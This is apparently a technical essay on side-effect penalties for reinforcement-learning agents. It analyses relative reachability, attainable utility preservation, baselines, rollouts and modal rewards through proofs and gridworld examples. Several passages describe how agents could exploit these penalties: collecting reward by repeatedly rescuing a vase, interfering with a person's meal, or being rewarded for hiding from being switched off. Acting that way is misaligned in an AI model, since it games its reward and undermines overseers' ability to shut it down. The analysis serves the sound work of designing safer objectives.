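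Krakovna and colleagues discuss a related problem in which a person walks into a room and, one time in ten, knocks over a vase. The agent should not interfere in that one case, and it should not break the vase in the other nine. An average over all ten cases does not distinguish the one case from the other nine, so they propose comparing the agent with a baseline that has the same random events, which in a simulator means the same random seed. They add that it is unclear how to do this outside a simulator.

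## What a penalty of zero guarantees

Krakovna and colleagues point out that the relative reachability (RR) penalty for an action is zero when the agent can afterwards reach every state at least as easily as it could from the baseline state. This condition on every state reduces to a condition on the baseline state alone. Their papers don't include the proof of this or most of its consequences, but all of it follows from the definitions above.

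### Zero without discounting

Call the agent's current state c and the baseline state b. With undiscounted reachability, R(c; b) is the highest probability with which any policy gets from c to b. Leaving rollouts aside for now,

$$d_{RR}(c; b) = 0 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad R(c; b) = 1$$

In words, RR is zero exactly when the agent can get to the baseline state with certainty.

Suppose first that RR is zero. RR is an average of terms that cannot be negative, so every term must be zero. The average includes a term for the state b. The reachability of b from itself is 1, so this term is 1 − R(c; b). It is zero only if R(c; b) = 1.

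Now suppose the agent can get from c to b with certainty. To reach any state s, it could go to b first and then follow the best policy for reaching s from there. This plan succeeds with probability at least R(b; s), so the best plan from c does too. No state is therefore harder to reach from c than from b, and every term in the sum is zero.

The second half of the proof uses a general rule about detours:

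$$R(c; s) \ \geq\ R(c; b) \cdot R(b; s)$$

*Optimal Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning via Quasimetric Learning* (2023) explains that such rules hold because the best value for getting from one state to another is a maximum over all plans, and only some of those plans pass through a given waypoint. In *Learning Temporal Distances*, Myers, Zheng and colleagues (2024) prove a version that also holds when transitions are random. They define a distance between states that works out to minus the logarithm of discounted reachability. The logarithm turns the product above into a sum, so the rule becomes the triangle inequality.

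The unreachability measure is 1 − R(c; b), so it is zero under the same condition as RR. The two measures can differ only in how they grade losses, and the detour rule limits even that difference:

$$\frac{d_{UR}}{|S|} \ \leq\ d_{RR} \ \leq\ d_{UR}$$

The lower limit holds because the term for b alone contributes $d_{UR}/|S|$. The upper limit holds because no term can exceed R(b; s) − R(c; b)·R(b; s), which is at most 1 − R(c; b). In the five-state world, unreachability is 1 for both irreversible moves. RR is 0.2 for leaving Home, which is the smallest value the limits allow, and 0.4 for the drop. A designer who cared only about what a penalty of zero guarantees could use unreachability and avoid computing every other state's reachability.

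Krakovna and colleagues also consider a version of RR that counts gains as well as losses. By the same argument, that version is zero only if the agent can get from c to b and from b to c with certainty. Suppose the agent takes a vase off a conveyor belt before the vase reaches the end, where it would have broken. Once the vase would have broken, the inaction baseline contains a broken vase. The agent can still put the vase back and let it break, so ordinary RR is zero. A broken vase can't be made whole again, so the version that counts gains is above zero.

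These results concern true reachability, and an agent usually has only estimates. Krakovna and colleagues' program counts only routes that the agent's own moves have shown to exist. In a deterministic world, an estimated R(c; b) of 1 therefore means that a real route exists, so an estimated RR of zero carries the same guarantee as a true zero. The estimated penalty may still be above zero merely because the agent has not yet found a route that exists.

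### Zero with discounting

Discounting changes what a penalty of zero means, because discounted RR is zero only if the agent is in the baseline state itself. If c and b are different states, getting from one to the other takes at least one step, so R(c; b) is at most the discount factor $\gamma_r$. The term for b alone then makes RR at least (1 − $\gamma_r$)/|S|. Myers and colleagues' distance is likewise zero only between a state and itself.

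This is why even the walk between the Hall and the Balcony has a penalty of 0.02, the smallest value above zero that the bound allows with $\gamma_r$ = 0.9. *Learning the Arrow of Time* (2019) proposes a different reachability measure, which should be zero on average for reversible transitions.

Since zero now means only that nothing has changed, a designer may want to know what a small penalty guarantees. The term for b gives a bound:

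$$R(c; b) \ \geq\ 1 - |S| \cdot d_{RR}(c; b)$$

In the five-state world, a penalty of 0.02 implies a reachability of at least 0.9, so the baseline state is at most one step away. In general, any penalty below 1/|S| implies that the baseline state can still be reached. This guarantee is useful only when there are few states. A room with 20 vases has more than a million states, so the penalty would have to be below one in a million to guarantee anything about the baseline state.

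Without discounting, random worlds cause a similar difficulty. Moldovan and Abbeel consider it too restrictive to require a return with probability 1, because there is almost always a tiny chance that an unlucky sequence of events will break the system. A robot helicopter in flight never has a return probability of exactly 1, so its undiscounted RR with the starting-state baseline is never zero.

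### What zero means under each baseline

With undiscounted reachability, a zero says that the agent can get to b. The designer's choice of baseline decides what b is.

With the starting-state baseline, a penalty of zero means that the agent can return to the start. If the penalty is zero at every step, the agent has followed Skalse and Abate's instruction to always be able to return there. In a deterministic world, the undiscounted unreachability penalty with a weight of 1 has the same effect as a reward of −1 in every state from which the start is unreachable, but the designer does not have to list those states.

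With the inaction baseline, a penalty of zero means that the agent can still reach the state the world would be in now if it had never acted. That state can be quite different from the starting state. If a person has eaten a sandwich in the meantime, nobody can restore the starting state, but the agent only needs to be able to reach the state in which the sandwich has been eaten. With the stepwise baseline, a penalty of zero means that the agent can still reach the state that would have resulted from skipping its last action.

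In a deterministic world, doing nothing always has a penalty of zero under both inaction baselines, because the agent is then in the baseline state. Krakovna and colleagues' 2020 paper says there is an incentive to interfere if some policy scores better than doing nothing when the task reward is removed and only the side-effect term remains. A penalty that is never negative and is always zero for doing nothing cannot create this incentive. Under the starting-state baseline, however, doing nothing may have a penalty above zero, as when the person eats the sandwich, and the agent may be able to lower it by interfering.

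The stepwise guarantee looks weaker than the others because it covers only one step at a time. In a world that stands still when the agent does nothing, this is not a problem. Skipping the last action would have left the agent where it was, so the baseline is simply the previous state. If the penalty is zero at every step, the agent can always get to its previous state, and from there to the one before. By the detour rule,

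$$R(s_t; s_0) \ \geq\ R(s_t; s_{t-1}) \cdot R(s_{t-1}; s_{t-2}) \cdots R(s_1; s_0) = 1$$

The agent has therefore been able to return to the start at every step, although the stepwise baseline never refers to the start. In a deterministic world the reverse is also true, because an agent that can return to the start can then repeat its earlier actions to get back to its previous state. The stepwise penalty is then zero.

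Small losses also compound. If each step leaves a 99 percent chance of getting back to the previous state, the unreachability penalty is 0.01 per step, but after 100 steps the formula guarantees only a 37 percent chance of returning to the start.

In a world that changes by itself, a penalty of zero at every step no longer guarantees that the robot can return to the start. Suppose the five-state world has a slippery ledge between the Balcony and the Garden. The robot can step from the Balcony onto the ledge and back again, but if it does nothing on the ledge, it slides into the Garden. Stepping onto the ledge has a penalty of zero because the robot can step back. At the next step the robot slides, and the penalty is zero again because skipping an action would have produced the same slide. The robot can no longer reach the Hall or the Balcony, but it has received no penalty.

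A changing world can also make the penalty positive for harmless moves. Suppose a robot walks between two rooms while a candle burns down, and the state includes the candle's length. After the robot walks to the second room, it can never be in the first room with the candle at its present length, because walking back takes time. Unreachability is therefore 1, its maximum, for every such step until the candle goes out. If the candle has 11 possible lengths, there are 22 states and RR is only 1/22, about 0.05, because the robot has lost just one state. The softer version of reachability, based on a distance between states, would make the penalty zero if the distance ignored the candle.

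### What rollouts add

Inaction rollouts can detect the slide from the ledge in advance. They also change what a zero guarantees.

During a rollout the agent only waits. Waiting cannot make an unreachable state reachable, since the agent could already have chosen to wait. In a deterministic world, each state is therefore reachable for the first m steps of the rollout and unreachable afterwards, where m may be infinite. With undiscounted reachability, the state's rollout value is $1 - \gamma^m$. The penalty is zero only if every state, including those that the rollout from b passes through, stays reachable from c for at least as many steps as from b. So a zero penalty now means that if the agent stopped acting, it could at any later time still reach the state the world would be in had it stopped one step earlier.

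In a changing world, the guarantees from zero penalties at successive steps combine under the stepwise baseline with rollouts, unlike under the plain stepwise baseline. Suppose the penalty has been zero at every step so far. From its current state, the agent can reach the state the world would be in now had it stopped acting one step ago. From there, it can reach the state the world would be in now had it stopped two steps ago, because the penalty was zero at that step too. Applying the same reasoning to each earlier step, the agent can reach the state the world would be in now had it never acted, which is the same guarantee the inaction baseline gives.

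However, the guarantee no longer holds after the first penalty above zero. The world now has six states. With a rollout discount of 0.9, stepping onto the ledge lowers the rollout values of the Hall, the Balcony and the ledge by 0.9 each, which averages to a penalty of 0.45 over the six states. After that, the penalty is zero whether the robot steps back or slides, so it gives the robot no reason to step back. Krakovna and colleagues describe two situations with this structure.

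#### The car whose no-op is a crash

The condition for zero explains why the agent on the winding road is not penalized for spilling coffee. At every moment of the drive, the baseline state is a wreck in which the coffee has spilled. RR is zero as long as the agent can still reach that wreck. A driver can always crash, so the penalty is zero whether or not the agent spills the coffee.

This applies only to effects that the crash would also have had. If the agent throws litter out of the window, a wreck on a clean road becomes unreachable, so RR is above zero.

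Counting gains makes matters worse, because the penalty would then favor a crash. Suppose the drive has only three states: driving with clean seats, driving with stained seats, and the wreck. The agent can reach all three from the clean car, two from the stained car, and only the wreck from the wreck. With the wreck as the baseline, the version of RR that counts gains gives a penalty of 2/3 at each step of careful driving, 1/3 with stained seats, and 0 after a crash. The task reward would have to outweigh this difference for the agent to prefer careful driving.

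Rollouts help only when the car sets off. If the car starts out parked, a rollout from the parked car shows a parked car, and a rollout from the moving car shows a crash. Pulling away therefore has a large penalty, but for the rest of the trip the driver gets no penalty for ruining anything the crash would have ruined. In the 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues say that the baseline policy should represent what happens by default, even if that is bad, because the agent does not cause those outcomes. This is reasonable for a person eating a meal, but much less so for a car that crashes only because its driver stopped steering.

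#### The door left open

In the 2020 paper's example, the wind breaks a vase if the agent leaves the door open on its way to the store. Consider only the ability to have a whole vase, with a rollout discount of 0.9, and suppose the agent can reopen a closed door and go back inside.

When the agent opens the door and steps out, a rollout from its new state has a whole vase for one step and a broken one afterwards, so the rollout value is 0.1. A rollout from inside the house has a whole vase forever, so its value is 1 and the loss is 0.9. At the next step, doing nothing would lead to a state with a broken vase and a rollout value of 0. If the agent closes the door, the rollout value is 1, and RR ignores the gain. If it leaves the door open, the rollout value is 0, the same as the baseline. The penalty for the second step is zero in both cases, so the total is 0.9 whether or not the vase survives.

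| Step | Stepwise baseline with rollouts | Starting-state baseline, no rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| Open the door and step out | 0.9 | 0 |
| Then close the door | 0 | 0 |
| Or leave it open | 0 | 1, at every later step |

Using the starting state as the baseline, with the agent in the house and the vase whole, gives the right incentive. While the agent stands outside the open door, it can still close the door in time and go back, so the penalty is zero. If it walks away, the vase breaks and the agent is penalized because it can never restore the starting state. The inaction baseline gives the same penalties, because nothing in the house changes while the agent stays inside.

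A guarantee that the agent is able to return means only that some policy succeeds, and the agent may not follow that policy. In the right-hand column, for example, the penalty is zero when the agent stands outside the open door, but only an immediate action will save the vase.

### Three kinds of ability and their auxiliary goals

Relative reachability measures only the ability to reach states. Attainable utility preservation (AUP) works with any reward function, so a designer can also include other abilities, but a penalty of zero then covers only the goals in the auxiliary set.

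The auxiliary goal for reaching a state y gives a reward of 1 the first time the agent arrives there and nothing afterwards. Its optimal value is the reachability of y. Moldovan and Abbeel count the reward only once by ending the process when the agent reaches its home state.

The ability to stay in a safe region indefinitely can be measured with a goal that gives a reward of 1 for every step until the agent first leaves the region. Turner and colleagues use a goal of this type in their shutdown example, where the region is all states in which the agent is on. If the agent can stay forever, the optimal value is 1/(1 − γ), or 10 with a discount factor of 0.9. Any lower value means that the agent will have to leave, or risks having to. But if it has to leave only after 100 steps, the value is 9.9997, so a penalty on the difference would be close to zero. A designer who worries about dangers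 many steps away needs a discount factor much closer to 1.

An agent that can return to a state may still be unable to stay safe. Suppose a robot boards a cable car that will pass through a restricted area three steps later and then return to the station. The robot can get back with certainty, so undiscounted RR without rollouts is zero, but the robot can no longer stay out of the restricted area. The value of the goal for staying out falls from 10 to 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71, and AUP with that goal in its auxiliary set penalizes the loss. Krakovna and colleagues mention a related gap in discounted RR. It ignores the rewards the agent gives up along the way, so a state one step away counts as easy to reach even if that step has a large negative reward.

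*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) tested the two requirements separately in a simulation of a rover exploring terrain with a crater. Without the requirement to be able to return, the rover soon reached a state with no safe path to its next target. With only that requirement, every state in the model counted as reachable, so the requirement did not keep the rover out of dangerous terrain. With both requirements, the rover explored over 80 percent of the area it could safely reach.

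The third ability is one the agent should lack. Skalse and Abate's instruction is to avoid states from which the agent could quickly become unsafe, so no policy should be able to reach some bad state z quickly. The natural auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for arriving at z, and its optimal value is the reachability of z. The designer wants this value to stay low.

| Ability | Auxiliary goal | If the agent loses it, the optimal value |
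|---|---|---|
| Reach state y | 1 on first arrival at y | falls |
| Stay in a region for good | 1 per step until the first exit | falls |
| Have no way to reach bad state z | 1 on first arrival at z | rises |

A penalty that counts only decreases in reachability adds nothing when the agent gains access to a state. Suppose a cabinet of poison is about to lock itself for good and the agent holds the door open. In the baseline state the cabinet is locked. The agent can still reach that state by letting go of the door, so undiscounted relative reachability (RR) is zero, even though the agent can now get to the poison and could not have done so from the baseline. Now suppose the cabinet would have stayed open and the agent destroys the poison. States with poison in them become unreachable, so RR is above zero and the agent is penalized for removing the danger.

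Reversing the sign of the reward does not help. If the goal gives −1 for arriving at z, its optimal value without discounting is minus the lowest probability of reaching z that any policy can achieve. A robot at the edge of a cliff can avoid falling, so this value is 0 at the edge, just as it is a mile away. The goal again measures only the ability to stay in a safe region. This happens because an optimal value is a maximum over policies, so it is high if at least one policy does well, and adding an option can never lower it.

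In a deterministic world that changes only when the agent acts, no action can give the agent undiscounted access to a state it could not already reach, because any state reachable after the action was already reachable through it. The agent gains such access through luck or by preventing a change, as with the cabinet. With discounting, every step toward a danger is a gain in access, which fits the word "quickly" in Skalse and Abate's instruction. If the Street in the five-state world is dangerous, dropping from the Balcony into the Garden raises the Street's discounted reachability from 0.81 to 0.9.

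A penalty on changes in both directions, such as AUP, also counts these increases. But it treats getting closer to a danger the same as getting closer to a harmless place, so with one goal per state and equal weights, the Street adds only 0.09/5 = 0.018 to the penalty for the drop. A designer could instead count only increases for goals that describe dangers and only decreases for all others, since Krakovna and colleagues' general formula leaves the choice of cost function open. The designer would then have to list the dangers in advance, which these penalties were meant to make unnecessary.

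## Why the penalty is not one fixed reward function

Reachability and optimal value depend on the transition function, so the penalties built from them do too. If a locksmith replaces the latch on the back door, the penalty for walking into the garden changes, although the designer has not touched the formula. Skalse and Abate call a reward with this property a *modal reward function*. Besides the state and the action, it takes the transition function τ as an input:

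$$R^{\Diamond}(s, a, \tau)$$

In one example, the agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching a goal state and −1 for entering any state from which it cannot return to its initial state. An ordinary (Markov) reward depends only on the state and the action.

### One environment or all of them

Skalse and Abate compare rewards by how they rank policies. Two rewards give the same ranking in an environment if, for every pair of policies, the policy that collects more of one reward on average also collects more of the other. Their Theorem 3 shows that for any modal reward and any single transition function, some Markov reward gives the same ranking. It also shows that no single Markov reward does so under every transition function, unless the modal reward is *vacuous*, meaning that its dependence on the transition function τ never affects the ranking. For example, a reward of 1 for delivering the box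 in one house and 2 in another is vacuous because doubling a reward leaves the ranking unchanged.

For the positive half, the proof fixes τ and defines R(s, a) = R^◇(s, a, τ). This R depends only on the state and the action, and it gives every policy the same total as the modal reward does. The negative half holds because a modal reward that one Markov reward could match everywhere is vacuous by definition.

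The negative half therefore matters only for instructions that are not vacuous. "Always be able to return to the hall" is not vacuous, and we can prove this with the two houses from the first section. Each house has two states, the Hall and the Garden. In one house the back door swings freely, and in the other it latches behind the robot. The modal reward is −1 for every step that ends in a state from which the robot cannot reach the Hall, and 0 otherwise.

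Suppose one robot always stays in the Hall and another walks into the Garden and stays there, with a discount factor of 0.9. Under the modal reward, both get a total of 0 in the house with the swinging door. In the house with the latch, the robot in the Hall gets 0 and the one in the Garden gets −10. No Markov reward R can replace the modal one, because R would have to give the two robots equal totals in the first house and unequal totals in the second, but each robot's total under R is the same in both houses, as in the first section.

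This argument holds only if the designer chooses the reward before knowing the house. *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams et al., 2023) compares 17 ways of specifying objectives and lets the designer pick a new objective for each environment. It counts one formalism as able to express another if, in every environment, the first can produce all of the second's rankings. By that test, Markov rewards can express every modal reward, because of the positive half of Theorem 3.

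The limitation is therefore milder than the one Skalse and Abate prove for tasks with several rewards. Suppose a designer ranks policies by one reward and uses a second only to break ties. Except in degenerate cases, no Markov reward gives that ranking, even in a single known environment.

### Why rank all policies and not only the best one

Skalse and Abate could have required only that the Markov reward have the right optimal policy. In a known environment, this is easy for any policy that picks one fixed action in each state. Their supplementary material does it with a reward of 0 for the chosen action and −1 for every other action.

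They ask for a reward that ranks all policies correctly because training rarely finds the best policy in a complex environment such as a robotics problem. The reward also has to correctly rank the imperfect policies that training produces. Subramani and colleagues adopt the same standard for the same reason.

Suppose the best policy keeps the way home open, and the reward is 0 for the right action in a state and −1 for a wrong one. With a discount factor of 0.9, a robot whose first two turns are wrong but harmless, and later ones right, gets −1.9. A robot that first walks through a door that locks behind it, then takes the right action in every state it reaches, gets −1. The best policy under this reward is correct, but training that falls short of it would favor the robot that locked itself out.

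A fixed reward that only matches the best policy in one known environment may still be enough. If an algorithm can calculate that policy exactly, the reward's ranking of the other policies has no effect on what the robot does. This is realistic in small worlds. In the gridworlds of the 2020 paper by Krakovna and colleagues, every agent with exact value estimates ended up with the optimal policy for its reward. A factory robot that will only work in one building also does not need a reward that suits other buildings.

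I think this reply is right for a single known environment, but a Markov reward cannot meet even the weaker standard across several. Suppose the robot earns 1 for each step that ends in the Garden and loses 2 for each step that ends in a place from which it cannot reach the Hall. In the house with the swinging door, going to the Garden is worth 10 and staying in the Hall is worth 0. In the house with the latch, going to the Garden is worth −10. A Markov reward gives each choice the same total in both houses, so it cannot make the Garden better in one and the Hall better in the other.

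### RR and AUP as recipes

Relative reachability (RR) and attainable utility preservation (AUP) avoid the problem because each is a formula that produces a new reward function for each environment. For example, the same undiscounted RR formula gives 0 for stepping into the Garden in the house with the swinging door, but 0.5 in the house with the latch, where the robot can no longer reach one of the two states.

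A modal reward spares the designer from mapping the environment, but the algorithm then has to map it. In their first paper, Krakovna and colleagues compute the reachability of every state from every other and use a simulator of the environment to find the baseline state. If a door swings freely in the simulator but latches in reality, the calculated penalty for walking through it is 0 until the algorithm learns about the latch, and the most direct way to learn about the latch is to walk through the door.

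Once the environment is fixed, the recipe's output is an ordinary reward only under some baselines.

| Baseline | What the penalty for a step depends on | Markov reward on the original states? |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | the new state | yes, if every episode starts in the same state |
| Stepwise inaction | the old state, the action and the new state | yes |
| Inaction, deterministic world | the new state and the number of steps so far | only if the state includes the time |
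| Inaction, random world | the new state and the baseline state | only if the state includes the baseline state |

The stepwise baseline is the state that would have followed if the agent had done nothing on its last step. The algorithm can calculate it from the state the agent was just in, so the agent needs no memory of earlier states. When the environment is random, the result of the no-op varies, but the average penalty still depends only on the previous state and the action. Inaction rollouts do not change this, because they start from the state the action led to and the state the no-op would have led to.

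The inaction baseline is different because it depends on how long the agent has been acting. Suppose a conveyor belt carries a vase through positions 0, 1 and 2, after which the vase falls off and breaks. The four states are these positions and "broken", and the robot can affect the vase only by smashing it. If it smashes the vase at once, the state is "broken" from then on. After one step, the baseline has the vase at position 1, from which positions 1 and 2 are reachable. The robot can no longer reach either, so undiscounted RR is 2/4 = 0.5. After two steps it is 0.25, and after three steps it is 0, because the vase would have broken anyway. The penalty takes three different values even though the robot is in the same state and takes the same action throughout.

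A designer can restore the Markov property by enlarging the state. In a deterministic world, adding the step number is enough. In a random world, two runs can reach the same step with different baselines, for example because a person walked into the room in only one of them. The future-task reward in the 2020 paper therefore takes a pair of states, the agent's own and the one the baseline policy would have reached, and the algorithm runs the two policies side by side. A world with a million states has up to a trillion such pairs, which is a drawback of the baseline that Krakovna and colleagues recommend for delayed effects.

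### Why gains do not cancel losses

RR ignores gains in ability and AUP penalizes them. A simpler penalty would be the signed difference between what the agent could do before and after, so that losses lower the reward and gains raise it. Because of what this formula rewards, neither method uses it.

Let V(s) be the weighted sum of all the values $V_x(s)$ that the penalty measures. In a world that stands still when the agent does nothing, the stepwise baseline is the previous state. The signed version then adds β times the change in V to the task reward, and this change splits into two parts:

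$$\beta\big[V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)\big] = \underbrace{\gamma \beta V(s_{t+1}) - \beta V(s_t)}_{\text{shaping}} + \underbrace{(1-\gamma)\,\beta V(s_{t+1})}_{\text{ability bonus}}$$

The first part has the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where Φ is any function of the state. This is *potential-based shaping*, which Skalse and Abate list among the changes to a reward that never affect the ranking of policies. In the discounted sum over a whole run, the term $\gamma^{t+1}\Phi(s_{t+1})$ appears with a plus sign at step t and a minus sign at step t + 1, so everything cancels except −Φ(s₀), which is the same for every policy.

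Only the ability bonus affects what the agent does. If V is the average discounted reachability of all states, then until the current task ends, this bonus is the basic future-task reward from the 2020 paper, without a reference agent. The signed penalty therefore rewards the agent for being in states from which it can reach many others quickly.

In the five-state world with a discount factor of 0.9, V is 0.819 at Home, 0.688 in the Hall, 0.722 on the Balcony, and 0.38 in the Garden and the Street. Suppose the robot walks from Home to the Garden and stays there, with β = 1. The three moves change V by −0.131, +0.034 and −0.342, and the discounted sum of these changes is −0.377. The split gives the same total, with −0.819 from the shaping terms and 0.442 from the ability bonuses. RR, which counts only losses, gives −0.526 for the same trip.

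The signed formula also creates reasons to act where the penalty should create none. A robot in the Hall with no task would walk to the Balcony, because V is higher there. With AUP's Street and Hall goals, the sum of the two optimal values is 15.56 at Home and 17.29 in the Hall, so the robot would be rewarded for leaving Home permanently. Worse, a signed difference would reward the robot that can hide from being switched off for hiding.

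#### Signed differences in a changing world

If the world changes by itself, the robot can exploit the signed formula with the plain stepwise baseline. Suppose the only ability that counts is having a whole vase, and a vase on the conveyor belt breaks one step later unless the robot lifts it off. Putting the vase on the belt earns 0, because the robot can still save it. Lifting it off earns β, because the vase would have broken if the robot had done nothing. By repeating this forever, the robot collects β every second step, for a discounted total of about 4.7β. RR gives 0 for both moves.

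Inaction rollouts remove this loophole. With a rollout discount of 0.9, putting the vase on the belt lowers its rollout value from 1 to 0.1, a loss of 0.9. Lifting it off one step later gains 1, which discounting reduces to 0.9, so the cycle earns nothing. This is an instance of a general rule. If the rollouts use the same discount factor as the task, the recursion for rollout values gives, in any deterministic world,

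$$\gamma\beta\big[RV(s_{t+1}) - RV(I(s_t))\big] = \beta\big[\gamma RV(s_{t+1}) - RV(s_t)\big] + (1-\gamma)\,\beta V(s_t)$$

where I(s) is the state that follows s after a no-op. The first term on the right is again shaping, this time with the rollout value as Φ, and the second is again the ability bonus. Rollouts therefore turn the signed formula into the basic future-task reward in changing worlds too.

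That reward gives the agent a reason to interfere. In the simplest example from Krakovna and colleagues' 2020 paper, a world has two states. Doing nothing leads from the first to the second, and another action keeps the world in the first. Think of the first state as a meal on the table and the second as the meal after a person has eaten it. If F(0) and F(1) are the probabilities that the future task needs the uneaten and the eaten meal, the agent does better by keeping the meal from the person whenever

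$$F(0) > (1 - \gamma)\,F(1)$$

With γ = 0.9, the agent interferes unless the eaten meal is at least ten times as likely to be needed. With equal probabilities, the paper's default, it always interferes.

Counting only losses, or counting changes in both directions, removes this incentive under the stepwise baseline, since no action can then score better than doing nothing. But the terms no longer cancel along a run, so the agent is penalized for ordinary movement. Under discounted RR, a robot that walks from the Hall to the Balcony and back is penalized 0.02 for the first move and about 0.05 for the second, because the second takes it one step further from the Balcony, the Garden and the Street. Under the signed formula, the terms for the two moves almost cancel.

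#### A difference in timing

The RR penalty matches the future-task reward with a reference agent only if it is multiplied by the same factor D, which is 1 − γ while the task continues and 1 when it ends. RR's own formula instead weights the penalty by β at every step. Suppose the robot loses 0.2 of its reachability with its first move, the baseline is inaction, and the episode ends when the robot delivers its box. Under the future-task reward, this loss lowers the return by 0.18β no matter when the task ends. Under RR, it lowers the return by 0.82β if the delivery takes five steps and by 1.04β if it takes seven. RR with the inaction baseline thus gives the robot an additional reason to finish quickly, which discourages a detour around a vase.

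### Affordance-based rewards

A modal reward can depend on the transition function in any way at all, which is too general for a learning algorithm. In their supplementary material, Skalse and Abate define a narrower class. An *affordance*, a term they borrow from psychology, is a reward function paired with its own discount factor, and it stands for something the agent could do. An *affordance-based reward* may depend on the old state, the action and the new state, and also on the optimal value of each affordance in both states:

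$$R^{\Diamond}\big(s, a, s', V^*_1(s), \ldots, V^*_k(s), V^*_1(s'), \ldots, V^*_k(s')\big)$$

The formula has to be continuous in the optimal values, so that a small change in a value makes only a small change in the reward.

If the environment changes only when the agent acts, RR and AUP with the stepwise baseline belong to this class, with one affordance for each state or auxiliary goal. If the environment also changes on its own, they compare the new state with the state a no-op would have produced. The definition doesn't allow the value of that third state as an input, so it would need a small extension to cover them. Skalse and Abate also note that their class arguably excludes the instruction never to enter a state where the agent could not receive feedback, because that instruction makes sense only if someone else is there to give feedback.

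#### Two examples and a reversal

For "you should always be able to return to the start state", Skalse and Abate use an affordance that gives 1 for entering the start state, with a discount factor very close to 1. They multiply the task reward R by the hyperbolic tangent of its value:

$$R^{\Diamond} = R(s, a, s') \cdot \tanh\big(V^*_1(s')\big)$$

The function tanh is 0 at 0 and approaches 1 for large inputs. If the agent can leave and re-enter the start state many times, the value is large and the task reward stays almost unchanged. If the agent has lost the way back, the value is 0 and the agent gets no reward.

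This works only if the task reward is never negative. Designers often give a reward of −1 for each step until the task is done, so that the agent finishes quickly. Suppose the robot needs five steps to deliver a box. If it keeps its way home throughout, its total reward is about −4.1. If it instead walks through a door that locks behind it, the factor becomes 0 and so does every later reward, which makes its total 0. The best policy is then to get locked out as soon as possible, contrary to the instruction.

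With nonnegative rewards, the formula has the same faults as the older criterion that protects only the starting state. A robot that breaks eggs to make an omelette earns nothing for the omelette and then has no reason to be careful with anything else.

Subtracting avoids the reversal, since losing the way home then lowers the reward whatever its sign. Skalse and Abate subtract in their second example, for the instruction never to enter a state from which the agent could quickly reach an unsafe one. The affordance gives 1 for entering an unsafe state, with a discount factor of 0.7, and the reward is

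$$R^{\Diamond} = R(s, a, s') - V^*_1(s')$$

If the agent can enter an unsafe state only once, the penalty is 1 when that state is one step away, 0.49 at three steps and 0.04 at ten. The low discount factor makes the penalty large only when the agent could reach the unsafe state quickly. The designer has to specify which states are unsafe, but not which states are close to them.

#### A learning algorithm

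Skalse and Abate sketch an algorithm for learning such a task. It has the same structure as Turner and colleagues' earlier algorithm for AUP, but uses affordances instead of auxiliary goals and the modal reward instead of R_AUP. It estimates the affordance values with Q-learning or another *off-policy* method, which learns the value of the best policy even while the agent follows a different one. The method must be off-policy because the agent has to learn how well it could get home even though it spends its time on other things.

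Skalse and Abate expect that the method could be proved to converge in the tabular case and would also work with neural networks, but they leave the proof, implementation and tests to future work. They also foresee an exploration problem, because an agent that mostly takes the actions that look best for its task may rarely visit the states that would teach it about its affordances. For example, a robot that never tries to return home could keep misjudging whether it can.

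The continuity condition matters because a reward of −1 given only when the estimated value of returning home is exactly 0 might never be given. If home is unreachable, the estimate may shrink toward 0 without reaching it. A continuous formula avoids this problem but makes a distant home hard to distinguish from an unreachable one. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a reward only for the first return, a home 500 steps away has a value of 0.007, almost the same as an unreachable one.

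Skalse and Abate suggest an alternative that uses probabilistic computation tree logic, a language for statements such as "the agent can get home with probability at least 0.99". Reinforcement learning methods for checking such statements already exist, and the reward could depend on the result. The result switches between true and false at 0.99, but an estimate that converges to the true probability eventually falls on the correct side of that threshold, unless the true probability is exactly 0.99.

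## What gets through when the penalty is weighed against reward

Relative reachability (RR) and attainable utility preservation (AUP) subtract a weighted penalty from the task reward, so the agent gives up an ability whenever doing so earns it more than the penalty. A rule such as "always be able to return home" would allow no exceptions.

### One state among a thousand

A robot starts at Home in a world with 1,000 states, and the door locks behind it when it leaves. Outside, it can still reach the other 999 states, so undiscounted RR is 1/1,000. With a penalty weight β of 1 and the stepwise baseline, the robot does better by leaving if that brings it more than 0.001 in reward. Home may be the only place where anyone can repair the robot, but RR is an average that weights all states equally.

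AUP dilutes losses in the same way. If the robot can pursue 1,000 auxiliary goals equally well and an action makes one of them impossible, PENALTY is a thousandth of SCALE, so the scaled penalty is λ/1,000.

Some losses bring a larger penalty. A state describes the whole world, so a robot that breaks a vase loses every state in which the vase is whole, which may be half of them. But the number of lost states can be a poor measure of how much a loss matters. Suppose a room contains a vase, which is whole or broken, and a doormat, which can lie in ten positions. Ignoring the robot's own position, there are 20 states. Breaking the vase removes 10 of them, for an RR of 0.5. Gluing the doormat to the floor removes 18, for an RR of 0.9.

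### How large the weight would have to be

A designer who wants to rule out every permanent loss can raise the weight. Suppose the world is deterministic and the task reward at each step lies between 0 and $r_{\max}$. An irreversible action makes the stepwise baseline state unreachable, so RR is at least 1/|S| for that step. From then on, the agent can collect at most $r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$ in discounted reward. Had it done nothing instead, it would have collected at least 0 and received no penalty. The irreversible action therefore never pays if

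$$\beta > \frac{|S|\; r_{\max}}{1-\gamma}$$

With 1,000 states, a largest reward of 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, the weight has to exceed 100,000. In some worlds, no smaller weight is enough. If the robot earns nothing at Home and 1 per step outside, leaving is worth 100 in total, but a weight of 99,000 gives a penalty of only 99.

The penalty weight needed depends on the baseline. If the environment doesn't change on its own, the starting-state baseline penalizes the same loss at every later step, so a weight of 1,000 is enough. Delayed damage requires a larger weight. If the stepwise baseline uses inaction rollouts with a discount factor of 0.99, damage that arrives 300 steps after the action counts for only about 5% of its full amount, and the weight has to be about 2 million.

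A weight of this size turns the penalty into a ban on irreversible actions, including making the omelette. Breaking the eggs makes at least one state unreachable, and the penalty for that exceeds all the reward the robot could get in the future. With discounted reachability, the ban also covers ordinary movement. If $\gamma_r$ is 0.99, every move to a different state has an RR of at least 0.01/1,000, so a weight of 100,000 gives a penalty of at least 1. A robot offered a reward of 1 for delivering a box five steps away would not set out.

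Krakovna and colleagues regard the exceptions as an advantage. They accept that a constraint works well when designers know exactly what the agent must avoid, but consider it too inflexible as a general criterion. They argue that the task reward carries information about which effects are intended, so a suitably weighted penalty can permit breaking the eggs while discouraging breaking the vase, without a list of permitted damage.

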